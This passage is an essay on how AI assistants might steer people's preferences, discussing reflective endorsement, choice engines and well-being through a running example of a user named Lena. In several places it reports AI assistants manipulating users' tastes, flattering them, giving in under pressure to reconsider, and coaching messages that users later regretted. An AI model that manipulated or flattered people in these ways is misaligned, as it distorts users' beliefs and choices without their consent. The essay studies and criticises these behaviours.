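The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its best-known form in a 1971 paper on free will. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a drug. A second-order desire is a kind of meta-preference, a desire about one's own desires, such as the wish not to crave the drug. If someone wants a particular desire to be the one they act on, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. His example of a second-order desire without a second-order volition is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving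 to understand them, but doesn't want to act on it.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to determine what he does. When he takes the drug anyway, he experiences the craving as a force that isn't his own. The willing addict couldn't stop either, but he is glad of his craving. Kanwal and Tran draw on Frankfurt when they describe the layer of preferences tied to a person's identity, which includes preferences about which motives should govern that person's actions.

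A system that aims at endorsed preferences should clearly help the unwilling addict crave the drug less. The willing addict is a harder case, because years of taking the drug may have produced his approval as well as his craving. The philosopher Gary Watson asked in 1975 why second-order desires should have any special authority, since they are only more desires. A person could also have a third-order desire to be less severe about his cravings, and so on.

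One answer is that approval counts, whatever its level, because the person still approves after learning the facts and giving them some careful thought. But then whether approval counts depends on what the person knows and how they think it over.

### Whose approval, and of what?

The target is to move a person towards preferences they would approve of having if they had time to think and the relevant information, including how the system works and what it would do to them. This still leaves three questions open.

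The approval can be actual or hypothetical. To get actual approval, the assistant could explain its plans to Lena, give her a few days and record her answer. That answer is hers, and anyone can check it, but she may have been tired or missed something important. Hypothetical approval corrects for tiredness and ignorance, but because she never gives it, someone else has to predict it. A company could easily persuade itself that Lena would approve of its product if she thought about it properly. Designers can limit this risk by treating her actual answers as evidence of what she would approve of on reflection, and by explaining any departure from them.

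People can also approve of a preference without approving of how they got it. Lena may be glad that she loves singing but angry that the assistant led her to it by making her evenings at home seem lonely. Conversely, a man might think a wine course he took was fair but wish he had never learnt to tell a good bottle from a cheap one. If designers count only approval of the resulting preference, they permit what the assistant did to Lena.

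Finally, the conclusions people reach on reflection may depend on the preferences they start with. If Lena reflected on clips in January, she would start out preferring to do something else, whereas in June, after policy A, she would start out loving them. She could reach different conclusions even with the same facts and the same amount of time, so the designers again have to choose a moment, this time for her reflection to start from.

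### Helping people choose what they would choose on reflection

*Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed economic version of this target. It starts with retirement saving. In one survey, more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more, and employers can raise saving by enrolling staff in a plan unless they opt out. But saving more for retirement may mean a smaller college fund for a child, more high-interest credit-card debt or fewer trips to see ageing parents, so whether a worker is better off depends partly on what she cares about.

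Let X stand for a person's preferences and circumstances, D(X) for what they actually choose, and D\*(X) for what they would choose if they had all the information they could feasibly get at the time, understood it and thought it through. Their error is

ε(X) = D(X) − D\*(X)

Ludwig and colleagues use this to compare existing approaches. People who argue for leaving choices alone assume that ε is close to zero. People who favour a nudge assume that all or most people err in the same direction. Traditional recommender systems are built on the assumption that errors average out to zero among people with similar features, which would make those people's choices a good guide to what they wanted.

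An invented example shows how a nudge can go wrong. Three workers each save a percentage of their pay, and a new default raises each worker's savings rate by four percentage points.

| Worker | Saves now | Would save on reflection | Error now | Error after the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 9 | −6 | −2 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 0 | +4 |
| Cleo, who is behind on her rent | 6 | 4 | +2 | +6 |

The three save too little on average, so the nudge pushes them in the right direction. It helps Ana, but it raises the average size of their errors from 2.7 to 4 points.

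Ludwig and colleagues want algorithms to act as "thought partners" that help each person find their own D\*. They call this state reflective equilibrium, a term from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for moral thinking in which a person adjusts principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Ludwig and colleagues use it more loosely, for the choice that a person's most considered judgement would support. On their definition, a decision isn't a mistake just because unexpected events make it turn out badly, or because the person's preferences later change. An algorithm can also do much of the reflecting, as long as the person makes the same choice.

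Their model is a savings programme called Save More Tomorrow, in which workers could talk to an investment consultant before deciding. Of 315 employees, 286 wanted his help. Among those who met him, 28% raised their contributions at once, 56% arranged to do so at their next pay rise, and 16% chose no increase. The consultant was not neutral, since his software usually recommended the highest contribution the plan allowed. But he capped the suggested increase at five percentage points for workers who weren't willing to go further, because he had found the full recommendation made people give up.

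### Two kinds of error and five remedies

*A comment on “Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium”* (Nagaraj, 2025) sorts the mistakes such a tool might correct into two kinds. A person makes a valuation error when they base a decision on wrong information, such as the wrong fuel consumption for a car. They make a choice error when they have the right information but don't pick the option that best fits their preferences, perhaps because a flashier car distracts them. Nagaraj also lists five ways AI can help, which the table applies to Lena.

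| Error | Remedy | What Lena's assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | Better predictions | Estimate how many months she would need to hold a simple conversation in Italian |
| Valuation | Clearer summaries | Show the total time and cost of each option side by side |
| Choice | A prompt to reflect | Ask her to pause before starting another clip |
| Choice | Help with reflecting | Ask what she hopes to get from her evenings, and follow up her answers |
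| Choice | Looking back | Ask on Sunday which evenings she was glad of |

There is good evidence that clearer information changes what people do. In New York, 47% of people who received a court summons for a minor offence failed to appear. A redesigned form that put the time and place near the top cut missed appearances by seven percentage points. Apparently, many people had misunderstood the original. Ludwig and colleagues gave the original form to a language model, which produced a clear summary in seconds, but they didn't test whether the summary would bring more people to court.

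Ludwig and colleagues give similar evidence on choice errors. In a classic experiment, 85% of students said they would spend the last of a research budget on an aeroplane that a rival had already surpassed. When the question didn't mention the money already spent, most refused. GPT-4o advised ignoring past spending when asked the first version. Ludwig and colleagues don't say how many of the students would have changed their minds if they had seen that advice.

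These remedies concern choices, but the target for Lena's assistant concerns preferences. This matters because X includes a person's preferences, so a system that changes them also changes D\*. Suppose that in January Lena watches clips for 90 minutes an evening, and on reflection would watch for 20. Her error is 70 minutes. The assistant could remove it by helping her stop after 20 minutes. It could also cultivate her taste for clips until, on reflection, she would watch for 80 minutes, which would reduce the error to 10 even though she still watches for 90. Ludwig and colleagues don't recommend this, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

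They discuss changing people as well as choices. In a Chicago programme called Becoming a Man, young men met weekly to discuss biases in their thinking and practise noticing them. In two randomised trials, the programme reduced arrests for violent crime by 45% to 50%. The participants may have come to want fights less, or they may have wanted them as much as ever but learnt to wait before acting. Arrest figures don't show which happened, but the young men could well endorse either change.

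### How to tell when someone has reflected enough

Designers who use reflective equilibrium as a target need a way to recognise it. Ludwig and colleagues suggest measuring how stable a decision is. The tool would give a small random sample of users extra suggestions, or describe the same decision to them differently. If a user's choice stays the same despite these changes, it is more likely to be the one they would make on reflection.

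Suppose Lena chooses between Italian and clips ten times, each time with different wording. If she picks Italian nine times, her choice seems considered. If she picks it five times, it probably depends on the wording. But a stable choice can still be mistaken, as when a gambler has heard every argument and still believes his numbers are due. A person's choices can also vary simply because they like both options equally. And by June, after policy A, Lena might pick clips ten times out of ten, so her choice would pass the test even though the assistant had given her that taste.

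Ludwig and colleagues call the method imperfect and offer another, which uses what researchers already know about when people judge badly. For example, a doctor who has just seen a dozen positive cases in a row may expect the next one to be negative, so a diagnosis made after a mixture of cases is probably closer to the doctor's considered judgement. An assistant could similarly give more weight to what Lena says on a Saturday morning than to what she does at midnight. That is reasonable if she is too tired at midnight to notice the time, but less so if midnight is when she admits what she enjoys, so the designers would have to know which is true.

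### Regret, flattery and ownership

Nagaraj broadly supports the proposal but doubts that reflection is enough, because people may be satisfied with a choice after careful thought and regret it decades later. He gives the example of a seventy-year-old who realises that a choice he endorsed on reflection hasn't survived time and experience. Ludwig and colleagues exclude such regret by definition, since D\* uses only what a person could know at the time. That is fair to the adviser, who can't be blamed for failing to foresee everything. But it doesn't settle whether the earlier or the later judgment matters for the person's life, and a test that rewords a question within the same week can't detect regret that comes thirty years later.

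Nagaraj's second objection is that real AI systems are not neutral partners. They can flatter users by amplifying whatever they already say they want, or sound so authoritative that users stop thinking. Even without flattery, the designers' choices can tilt someone's reflection towards whatever the system prioritises. If Lena's assistant has detailed records of her Italian progress but none of her friendships, it may keep asking her about her Italian. Nagaraj suggests that systems could present opposing arguments, give dissenting explanations and display their uncertainty. He adds that an adviser, like a human coach or therapist, can be useful without being perfect.

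His third objection concerns ownership. People tend to value outcomes more, and regret them less, when they feel the decision was theirs. Research on the "IKEA effect" similarly finds that people value things more when they have put effort into making them. Advice from an AI system may therefore lead to a better choice that the person cares about less and is less likely to stick to. Ludwig and colleagues partly agree. They mention that people may respect a decision more if they worked on it, but they treat the amount of personal effort as a design choice with benefits and drawbacks. That seems right for choosing a credit card but doubtful for Lena's preferences, because she can hardly be said to endorse a taste that someone else's reasoning approved for her.

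To try out the proposal, Nagaraj ran a simulation in which two AI agents each chose between a practical car and a luxury car. He designed one to be easily tempted by the luxury car, against its own "reflective" preference. Without help, that agent chose the luxury car. It still did so when both agents received a general message in favour of practical cars before choosing. It switched to the practical car when the simulation instead sent a reminder to an agent that had picked the luxury car, telling it to reflect on its own values and choose again.

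This shows that the proposal can work in a case built to fit it. Nagaraj supplied both the bias and the correct answer, which nobody can do for a real buyer. The reminder also differed from the other remedy in several ways, since it came later, referred to the agent's own values and gave the agent a second chance. Only agents that had picked the luxury car received the reminder, so a buyer who wanted luxury on reflection would also have been questioned, while a buyer who had wrongly chosen the practical car would not.

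Language models are also poor stand-ins for human buyers here because they give in easily when told to reconsider. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), thirteen models chose the better of two texts, and the experimenter then told them that the other was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model gave in 91.4% of the time. Nagaraj's reminder was gentler, but an agent that changes its answer when asked to think again may be complying rather than reflecting. He calls the simulation an imperfect "finger exercise", and a trial with human buyers would be the natural next step.

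### Endorsement as one limit among five

Kanwal and Tran give endorsement a smaller role. In their framework, a system tries to improve the person's well-being over time, which it can only estimate, and endorsement is one of five limits on how it may do so. They call these limits "meta-preferences", although designers can impose them whether or not a particular user has asked for them:

- Inner coherence: the system shouldn't cause too much conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, such as cravings and values.
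- Reflective endorsement: the person, as they are at the end, shouldn't be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- Bounded influence: the system has a limited budget for moving preferences away from a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences shouldn't grow, on average.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

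The model also separates the system's actions, which an algorithm learns, from the structure of the interaction, which designers and institutions set. The structure includes how the system frames options and asks for input. Suggesting clips at midnight is an action that Lena's assistant might learn. Autoplay is part of the structure, so retraining the assistant would not remove it.

Inner coherence limits the total conflict over time:

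Σ_t γ^t D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε_coh

Here θ_t is the person's preferences at time t, s_t is their situation, D_coh measures how much the layers disagree, a γ below 1 gives later conflict less weight, and ε_coh is the tolerance. D_coh could, for example, count the pairs of options that two layers rank in opposite order. If in January Lena's cravings rank clips first, then the digest, then Italian, and her values rank them in reverse, all three pairs conflict.

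Policy C might reduce the conflict from 3 to 2, 1 and 0 over four months by making her crave Italian more, for a total of 6 when γ is 1. Policy A might produce the same figures by weakening her belief that Italian is worth the effort. A limit on conflict would therefore allow both policies or neither, even though Policy C changes her cravings to fit her values and Policy A changes her values to fit her cravings.

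The endorsement limit is

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

where τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, and D_refl is their dissatisfaction in hindsight. It is high if they think that some readily available change would have been better. Like the other objectives that use the final self as judge, it asks someone whom the system has helped to form.

A simple way to fill in the formula is to define dissatisfaction as the final Lena's rating of her best alternative minus her rating of what actually happened, with negative results counted as zero. After policy A, she rates the clips at 9. If she rates her best alternative at 5, her dissatisfaction is zero. After policy C, she rates the lessons at 7. If she has heard about the choir by then and would rate it at 8, her dissatisfaction is 1. With a tolerance of half a point, the clips pass and the lessons fail, although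 on informed reflection she rated the lessons three times as high as the clips.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on the date of the evaluation and mention alternatives, such as requiring endorsement over a period. If that period included January, the limit would count against the choir as well as the clips, as Pettigrew's test did. Another option is to wait until Lena has been without the assistant for a month, tell her how she acquired her taste, and then ask whether she endorses it. A liking that depended on autoplay might fade by then, though one that had become a habit might not.

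The remaining limits rule out some bad methods. Under epistemic integrity, the assistant couldn't draw Lena to the choir with false claims about what singing does for her health. Kanwal and Tran apply this limit only to facts, not to moral disagreements. They report that in their earlier research, correcting students' mistaken theories about education changed what the students wanted from it. Under the empowerment limit, an assistant that was unsure about Lena would suggest a trial rehearsal before a year's membership. But if Lena came to love clips while having her facts right and keeping her evenings free, both limits would be satisfied, and only the influence budget might rule out the change.

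### Can a system manufacture approval?

Policy A gets Lena's approval by changing her taste over months. Experiments on choice blindness suggest there may be a much quicker way. In the original 2005 study, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. In a 2012 survey about moral and political questions, which people presumably care about more, participants noticed between a third and a half of the answers the researchers had altered.

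Wu tried this on the kind of judgement that companies use to train chat assistants. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had selected it and asked them to justify the choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that explained the name "morning star" by reference to Venus. The participant then saw an answer that called Lucifer himself a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

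The 91% probably overstates how many people approved of the swapped text. Only an explicit statement that the text wasn't their choice counted as detection, so people who merely criticised it were counted as fooled. Some awareness of the manipulation was shown by 40% of participants, including nine who described it afterwards but had never objected. The stakes were also low, and many participants may not have cared which response was better, since they agreed with earlier raters of the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Lena has more at stake with her choir, and would surely notice if someone replaced it with 90 minutes of clips and told her she had asked for them.

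Two older experiments that Wu cites are more worrying, because the false choice had later effects. In one, people who were misled into thinking they had chosen a particular face favoured that face in later choices. In the other, researchers secretly reversed people's answers on political issues, which shifted how those people intended to vote. An assistant that told Lena each week, "You said you enjoyed the clips most", could therefore make her prefer the clips even if she hadn't before.

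A defender of endorsement can reply that someone who is wrong about her own past choices isn't informed, so her approval doesn't count. Before relying on it, the designers would have to show her an accurate record and ask again. I think of this as a condition on evidence rather than a defeat for the target:

 choice blindness discredits approval that a company collects with a questionnaire, and does less damage to approval that a person gives after seeing how her taste arose. Disclosure can also come too late. In the experiments on biased writing assistants, an explanation afterwards didn't undo the shift in people's attitudes.

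Wu recommends asking people to state their criteria before they commit to a choice. Lena's assistant could ask her in January what she wants from her evenings and show her the answer in June. She could still change her mind, but seeing her earlier answer would keep her from mistaking her new view for her old one.

### Is there a true preference under the errors?

Talk of correcting people's errors suggests that they have true preferences underneath. In a 2016 paper, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that behavioural economists often treat a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, an adviser who removes the faults will find the agent's true preferences.

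Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden discuss a man in a cafeteria who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. He may know all about both and regret neither choice. They see no reason why a version of him with perfect information, attention and self-control, but otherwise the same feelings, must prefer one dish regardless of where it stands. The display affects how much he wants each dish, and wanting what looks appealing isn't a mistake in reasoning. If they are right, he has no true preference between the two for an adviser to find.

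The reasoning can also be circular. An economist may identify mistakes as choices that conflict with someone's true preferences, and then infer the true preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. But some errors are recognisable without knowing what a person wants. A defendant who misreads the date on a summons has made a mistake whatever his preferences are. Correcting such errors is the safest part of the proposal by Ludwig and colleagues, but it wouldn't settle the man's choice between cake and fruit.

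A defender of reflective equilibrium need not assume that people have hidden preferences, only that careful thought would lead a person to a preference, even if they had no settled one beforehand. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) takes this view. It describes people as forming preferences in new situations by reflecting, which turns their underlying values into concrete wants, and cites research in which people gave more stable answers after being prompted to weigh the trade-offs.

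But if reflection forms preferences, the way someone reflects can affect the result. Suppose the assistant starts by asking Lena what she would like to be able to do in five years. She thinks of Italy and rates the lessons above the choir. If it starts by asking whom she would like to see more often, she may rate the choir higher. Both conversations could be accurate and unhurried, and her answers might be stable after either one. An assistant that chose the first question would still be steering her, just as it would if it chose the lessons for her.

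Designers could respond by running the reflection in several ways and counting a preference as endorsed only if it survives all of them. Lena might approve of both Italian and singing, but not the clips, whichever question came first. This test would then rule out policy A and leave Lena to choose between C and D. It would not always identify a single best answer, but it would keep most of the appeal of aiming at endorsed preferences.

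Sugden would rather judge institutions by the opportunities they give people than by how well they satisfy any preferences, true or otherwise. This standard doesn't require finding an inner agent, but it gives less protection against policy A, because Lena remains free to close the app every evening.

### Approving of advice that weakens judgement

Another problem is that people may approve of influence that makes them worse at judging. In a study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found higher approval where there was more potential for disempowerment. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. By values they mean deeper principles that guide someone across many situations and that each person has to discover for themselves. An assistant that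 substitutes its own values for the user's, however good, therefore risks disempowering the user.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, estimates that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort users' beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 their actions. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Users mostly asked what they should do or whether they were in the wrong, and accepted the answer without resistance.

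Approval differed when there were signs that the influence had taken effect. Users who appeared to have acted against their values gave fewer positive ratings than average. In about 50 cases, people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave more positive ratings than average.

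This contrast seems to offer only limited support for favouring reflection over immediate approval. Sharma and colleagues note that they often identified distorted actions by expressions of regret, which partly explains the low ratings in that group. The ratings were also voluntary and apply to whole conversations. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that encouraged them to use their own judgement. In their main sample, the researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, which are the closest of the three kinds of distortion to a change in preferences. They warn that people may not notice such a change for years, or may notice it and not tell Claude.

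They also tested whether training on human approval would make the problem worse. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had a model produce 32 replies to each, and selected among the replies with a standard preference model, which predicts which ones people would favour. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. Training of this kind may not cause models to disempower users, but it doesn't reliably stop them from doing so.

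Requiring informed endorsement on reflection rules out most of these cases, because a thumbs-up in the moment isn't endorsement and someone with false beliefs isn't informed. It doesn't rule out the case of a user who thinks it over and decides she would rather let Claude handle her difficult messages. Sharma and colleagues accept that their results could reflect a lasting human wish to defer, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Adults sometimes choose to hand over authority, and few people feel diminished by relying on satellite navigation.

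Deferring about values is riskier because it can weaken the judgement that reflection depends on. If Lena asks the assistant every evening whether she has spent her time well, she may get out of the habit of deciding for herself. When the assistant later asks whether she endorses her preferences, she may ask it what to say. A designer who aims at endorsement therefore has to protect her judgement, for instance by having her answer before she hears the assistant's view.

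### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their assistants

Both companies publish documents on how their models should behave, and one of them, Anthropic's constitution, explicitly refers to endorsement. The constitution, which was published in January 2026 and covers Anthropic's general-access Claude models, treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the case changes if they have said that they want to improve.

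The constitution says Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It treats influence as suspect if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing it, or if the person would be upset to find out. This rule about disclosure depends on whether the person would approve of the method, whereas the rule about reliance depends on whether they would approve of the habit. Together they would count against making Lena's evenings seem lonely, even if she ended up loving the choir.

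Both rules depend on Claude's prediction of what a person would think, and that prediction could be flattering or wrong. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and says it directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. The conversations in which users sent scripted messages and regretted them show what falling short can look like.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis, and tells it not to flatter them. These rules restrict who may choose the direction of steering. If Lena asked for help in learning to love clips, an assistant could give it without breaking them. Under a test of reflective endorsement, it would first have to consider her 3 out of 10.

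## Should steering aim at well-being, whatever people want?

On informed reflection, Lena rates the Italian lessons 9 out of 10 and the choir 7. But the choir is better for her, with a well-being score of 8 compared with 6 for the lessons. People can misjudge what will be good for them even after careful thought. A designer might therefore aim directly at Lena's well-being and steer her towards the choir, whatever she says she wants. The designer would need an account of what well-being is, a way to measure it, and a justification for acting on the result instead of on Lena's own judgement.

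### Three theories, three targets

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three groups. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) discusses all three as guides for regulators and finds serious problems with each.

Hedonists think well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering, so a hedonist designer would aim at good moods. Researchers measure moods by asking people at random moments how they feel, or by asking how often they have recently felt happy or anxious. Sunstein objects that people also care about other things. He imagines a professional tennis player who doesn't find tennis much fun but wants to see how good she can get, and a man who works long, tiring days in public service and doesn't want to do anything else. An assistant that maximised mood might encourage both to quit.

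Desire theorists think that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Nobody can list all of a person's desires, so researchers often use life satisfaction, the person's own rating of their life as a whole, as a rough substitute. Desire theory can account for the tennis player's ambition, but it raises again the question of whose judgment counts when preferences change.

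Objective-list theorists think that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include health, friendship and knowledge. A designer could measure how much Lena sleeps, whether she is ill and how often she sees her friends. Sunstein finds these theories appealing in some cases but thinks they are hard to reconcile with how much people differ.

The choice of theory can change which policy looks best. Suppose Lena's well-being scores are averages of three invented measures, each out of ten:

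| Policy | Mood during the evening | Life satisfaction | Health and relationships | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short clips | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| B: brief news digest | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C: language study | 5 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| D: choir | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

A designer who counted only mood would choose the clips, one who counted only life satisfaction would choose Italian, and one who counted only health and relationships would choose the choir. The choir also has the highest average score. The clips overtake it only if mood gets more than five-sixths of the total weight, and Italian does so only if life satisfaction gets more than seven-ninths, with the remaining weight split equally between the other two measures. People who disagree about what well-being is could therefore still agree on the choir for Lena's evenings. If the scores were closer, though, a company could pick whichever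 weights favoured its product.

### Wants that have adjusted to a bad situation

The strongest reason to look past what people want is that their wants may have adjusted to what they can get. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to ask why satisfied wants should be the measure of a good society if people have stopped wanting what they can't have. The fox changes only his belief about the grapes, but Elster's question would also apply if the fox had stopped liking sweet grapes.

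Elster distinguished this kind of adjustment from deliberate self-discipline. A Stoic who trains himself to want less knows what he is doing and why, whereas the fox's preference changes without his noticing, because wanting something out of reach is unpleasant.

Martha Nussbaum described more serious cases in *Women and Human Development* (2000), which draws on her visits to India. One woman, Vasanti, stayed for years in an abusive marriage and seems to have thought the abuse was painful but something women had to put up with. Another, Jayamma, carried bricks for lower pay than men received and had no chance of promotion, but didn't complain. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, malnourished women without a reliable supply of clean water did not consider their conditions unhealthy until a government programme told them about alternatives, after which they began to demand better. An AI system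 that served the preferences these women had before the programme might never have mentioned clean water to them.

But almost everyone's preferences adjust to their circumstances. A runner who injures her knee may take up swimming and come to love it. Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that a person's own appraisal of them separates these from the unworthy ones. The swimmer can know how she came to like swimming and still approve of the preference, whereas the women in Andhra Pradesh rejected what they had once accepted when they knew more.

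Bruckner's test works less well when deprivation has also affected the person's standards. Someone who grew up hearing that she deserves little may approve of wanting little. Nussbaum proposes giving people real opportunities, which she calls capabilities, and letting them decide whether to use them. For example, someone with plenty of food can choose to fast, but a starving person has no such choice.

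A designer could apply the same idea to an isolated man who has stopped wanting friends and wants only to talk to a chatbot. The chatbot could tell him about a weekly chess club and help him get there, without trying to make him dislike their conversations. If he goes a few times and still prefers the chatbot, his preference deserves more respect than before. This is much weaker steering than making him want friends because friendship is on someone's list of what makes a life good.

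### Sunstein's choice engines

In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) proposes that AI "choice engines" could improve people's lives and still leave them free to choose. These tools ask people about their circumstances and preferences, then recommend what to choose. Someone might ask for a laptop that costs under $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours. An engine could also correct for present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. For example, it could point out that a car costing $800 more would save its buyer $8,000 over ten years.

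Choice engines can be more or less paternalistic. One that offers Lena a menu of activities need not be paternalistic at all. A moderately paternalistic engine would require her to confirm her choice or click several times before it played a clip. A highly paternalistic one would block clips or make them extremely hard to find.

Sunstein favours personalised engines because the same intervention can help some people and harm others. Calorie labels seem to affect people without self-control problems more than those with them. Some households would pay not to receive reports on their energy use. In one large sample, the average person would have paid about a dollar to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks.

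Suppose reminders about the choir would raise well-being by two points for 60 users out of 100 and lower it by two points for the other 40. If all 100 get reminders, the average gain is 0.4 points per user. If only the 60 who benefit get them, the average gain across all 100 is 1.2 points. But to target the reminders this well, the company would need detailed knowledge of each user's weaknesses, which it could also use to exploit them.

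Sunstein's 2020 paper suggests when an outsider may override someone's choice. He proposes a working presumption that people are the best judges of what promotes their own well-being, as long as they have adequate information and are sufficiently free from behavioural biases. Regulators can test this by looking at what people choose in four situations:

- when they are well informed;
- when they choose actively instead of accepting a default;
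- when they are free from present bias or unrealistic optimism;
- when they consider all the important features of their options.

In most cases this supports "means paternalism", which helps people reach their own ends, much as a GPS device helps a driver reach a destination. Sunstein discusses the economist Douglas Bernheim's example of Norma, who wants an apple but mistakenly picks a box with a pear in it. Correcting her mistake doesn't question her taste in fruit. But Sunstein notes that Norma may want an apple only because she expects it to taste good or keep her healthy, and she could be wrong about that too. At the most general level, everyone wants a good life, and almost every other choice is a means to one. An engine that respected only that general aim could override nearly any choice in the name of the person's own ends.

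The presumption can also be rebutted, so Sunstein's view goes beyond informed preferences. He thinks preferences lose their authority if they are adaptations to injustice or acute deprivation, or if they lead to a life that is bad on any reasonable account, such as one that is painful, brutal or short. But he thinks the range of good lives is very wide, so regulators should hesitate before overriding informed choices.

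For Lena, this comes close to reflective endorsement. None of her four possible futures is terrible, so under Sunstein's presumption outsiders would defer to an informed preference for Italian, even if the choir would do her more good. By June, the presumption could also apply to an informed love of clips. It covers when outsiders should defer to a choice, but it doesn't settle whether an assistant should have created the preference behind that choice.

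### Why people object to being steered for their own good

Opponents of paternalism argue that the designer may be wrong about what is good for people. John Stuart Mill thought ordinary people know far more about their own lives than any outsider, who has to rely on general assumptions that may not fit their case. Friedrich Hayek based much of his argument for liberty on how little planners know. An assistant may have five months of data on Lena's evenings without knowing that she promised her late father she would learn Italian.

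This argument is weaker for unfamiliar experiences. As Sunstein notes, people may know how they feel now without knowing how they will feel later. Lena initially rated the choir 3, partly because she had never sung in one. An assistant with records from thousands of new singers might predict her enjoyment better than she could, but its prediction would still depend on how those records measured a good result.

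Better predictions also wouldn't resolve the objection that steering may harm people even if it works. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron worries about people's self-respect when others manipulate their choices for their own good, even if the manipulators are right about what that is.

Sunstein (2026) returns to these concerns in *Liberal AI*, which argues that choice engines can respect autonomy and dignity by preserving freedom of choice, but calls for legal safeguards because the engines could also deceive people or serve the interests of whoever controls them. *Brave New Nudge*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists, replies that an engine could be dangerous even when it works as intended. Mill also thought that people develop their judgement by making choices, as they develop muscles by using them. Someone who accepts good recommendations for ten years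 may still have every option but lose the ability to assess them.

The essay also argues that the engine has to decide what counts as a bias. If Lena watches clips instead of practising Italian, the engine could classify this as poor self-control or as a reasonable preference for rest. As she follows its advice, her preferences may move towards its model of her, and its recommendations will then seem more and more accurate.

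The Cosmos Institute essay cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which school students with ChatGPT did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the drop in exam performance, so designers may be able to protect people's judgement by making AI systems give less complete help. However, the experiment tested only mathematics. Nobody has shown that relying on a choice engine weakens people's judgement about how to live, although few people have relied on one long enough to find out.

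### What happens when people leave Facebook and Instagram

If people's use of a product closely matched what was good for them, designers would have less reason to override their choices. Researchers have paid people to leave social media, and the results suggest that the two differ, but usually not by much.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and other economists ran a randomised experiment with 2,897 Facebook users before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks reported an improvement in well-being of about 0.09 standard deviations. They also used Facebook less for weeks after the payments ended, perhaps because they had broken a habit or learnt that they didn't miss it.

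*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, conducted before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27% of participants to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest to stay off for only the first week. Before and after, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks, and the researchers combined the answers into an index.

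| Experiment | Time off the platform | Improvement in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 4 weeks | 0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | 6 weeks compared with 1 | 0.060 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 6 weeks compared with 1 | 0.041 |

The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested. Averaged over the three feelings and both platforms, the change was equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". For comparison, an earlier review of psychological interventions such as therapy and mindfulness found an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations. Some groups may benefit more from leaving. Among women aged 18 to 24, Instagram deactivation improved the index by 0.111 standard deviations, but the researchers had not planned this comparison.

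The results also depend on what people did instead. Deactivating Facebook reduced time on Facebook by 37 minutes a day, but total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and other apps. It can't show how people would have felt if they had spent the time with friends.

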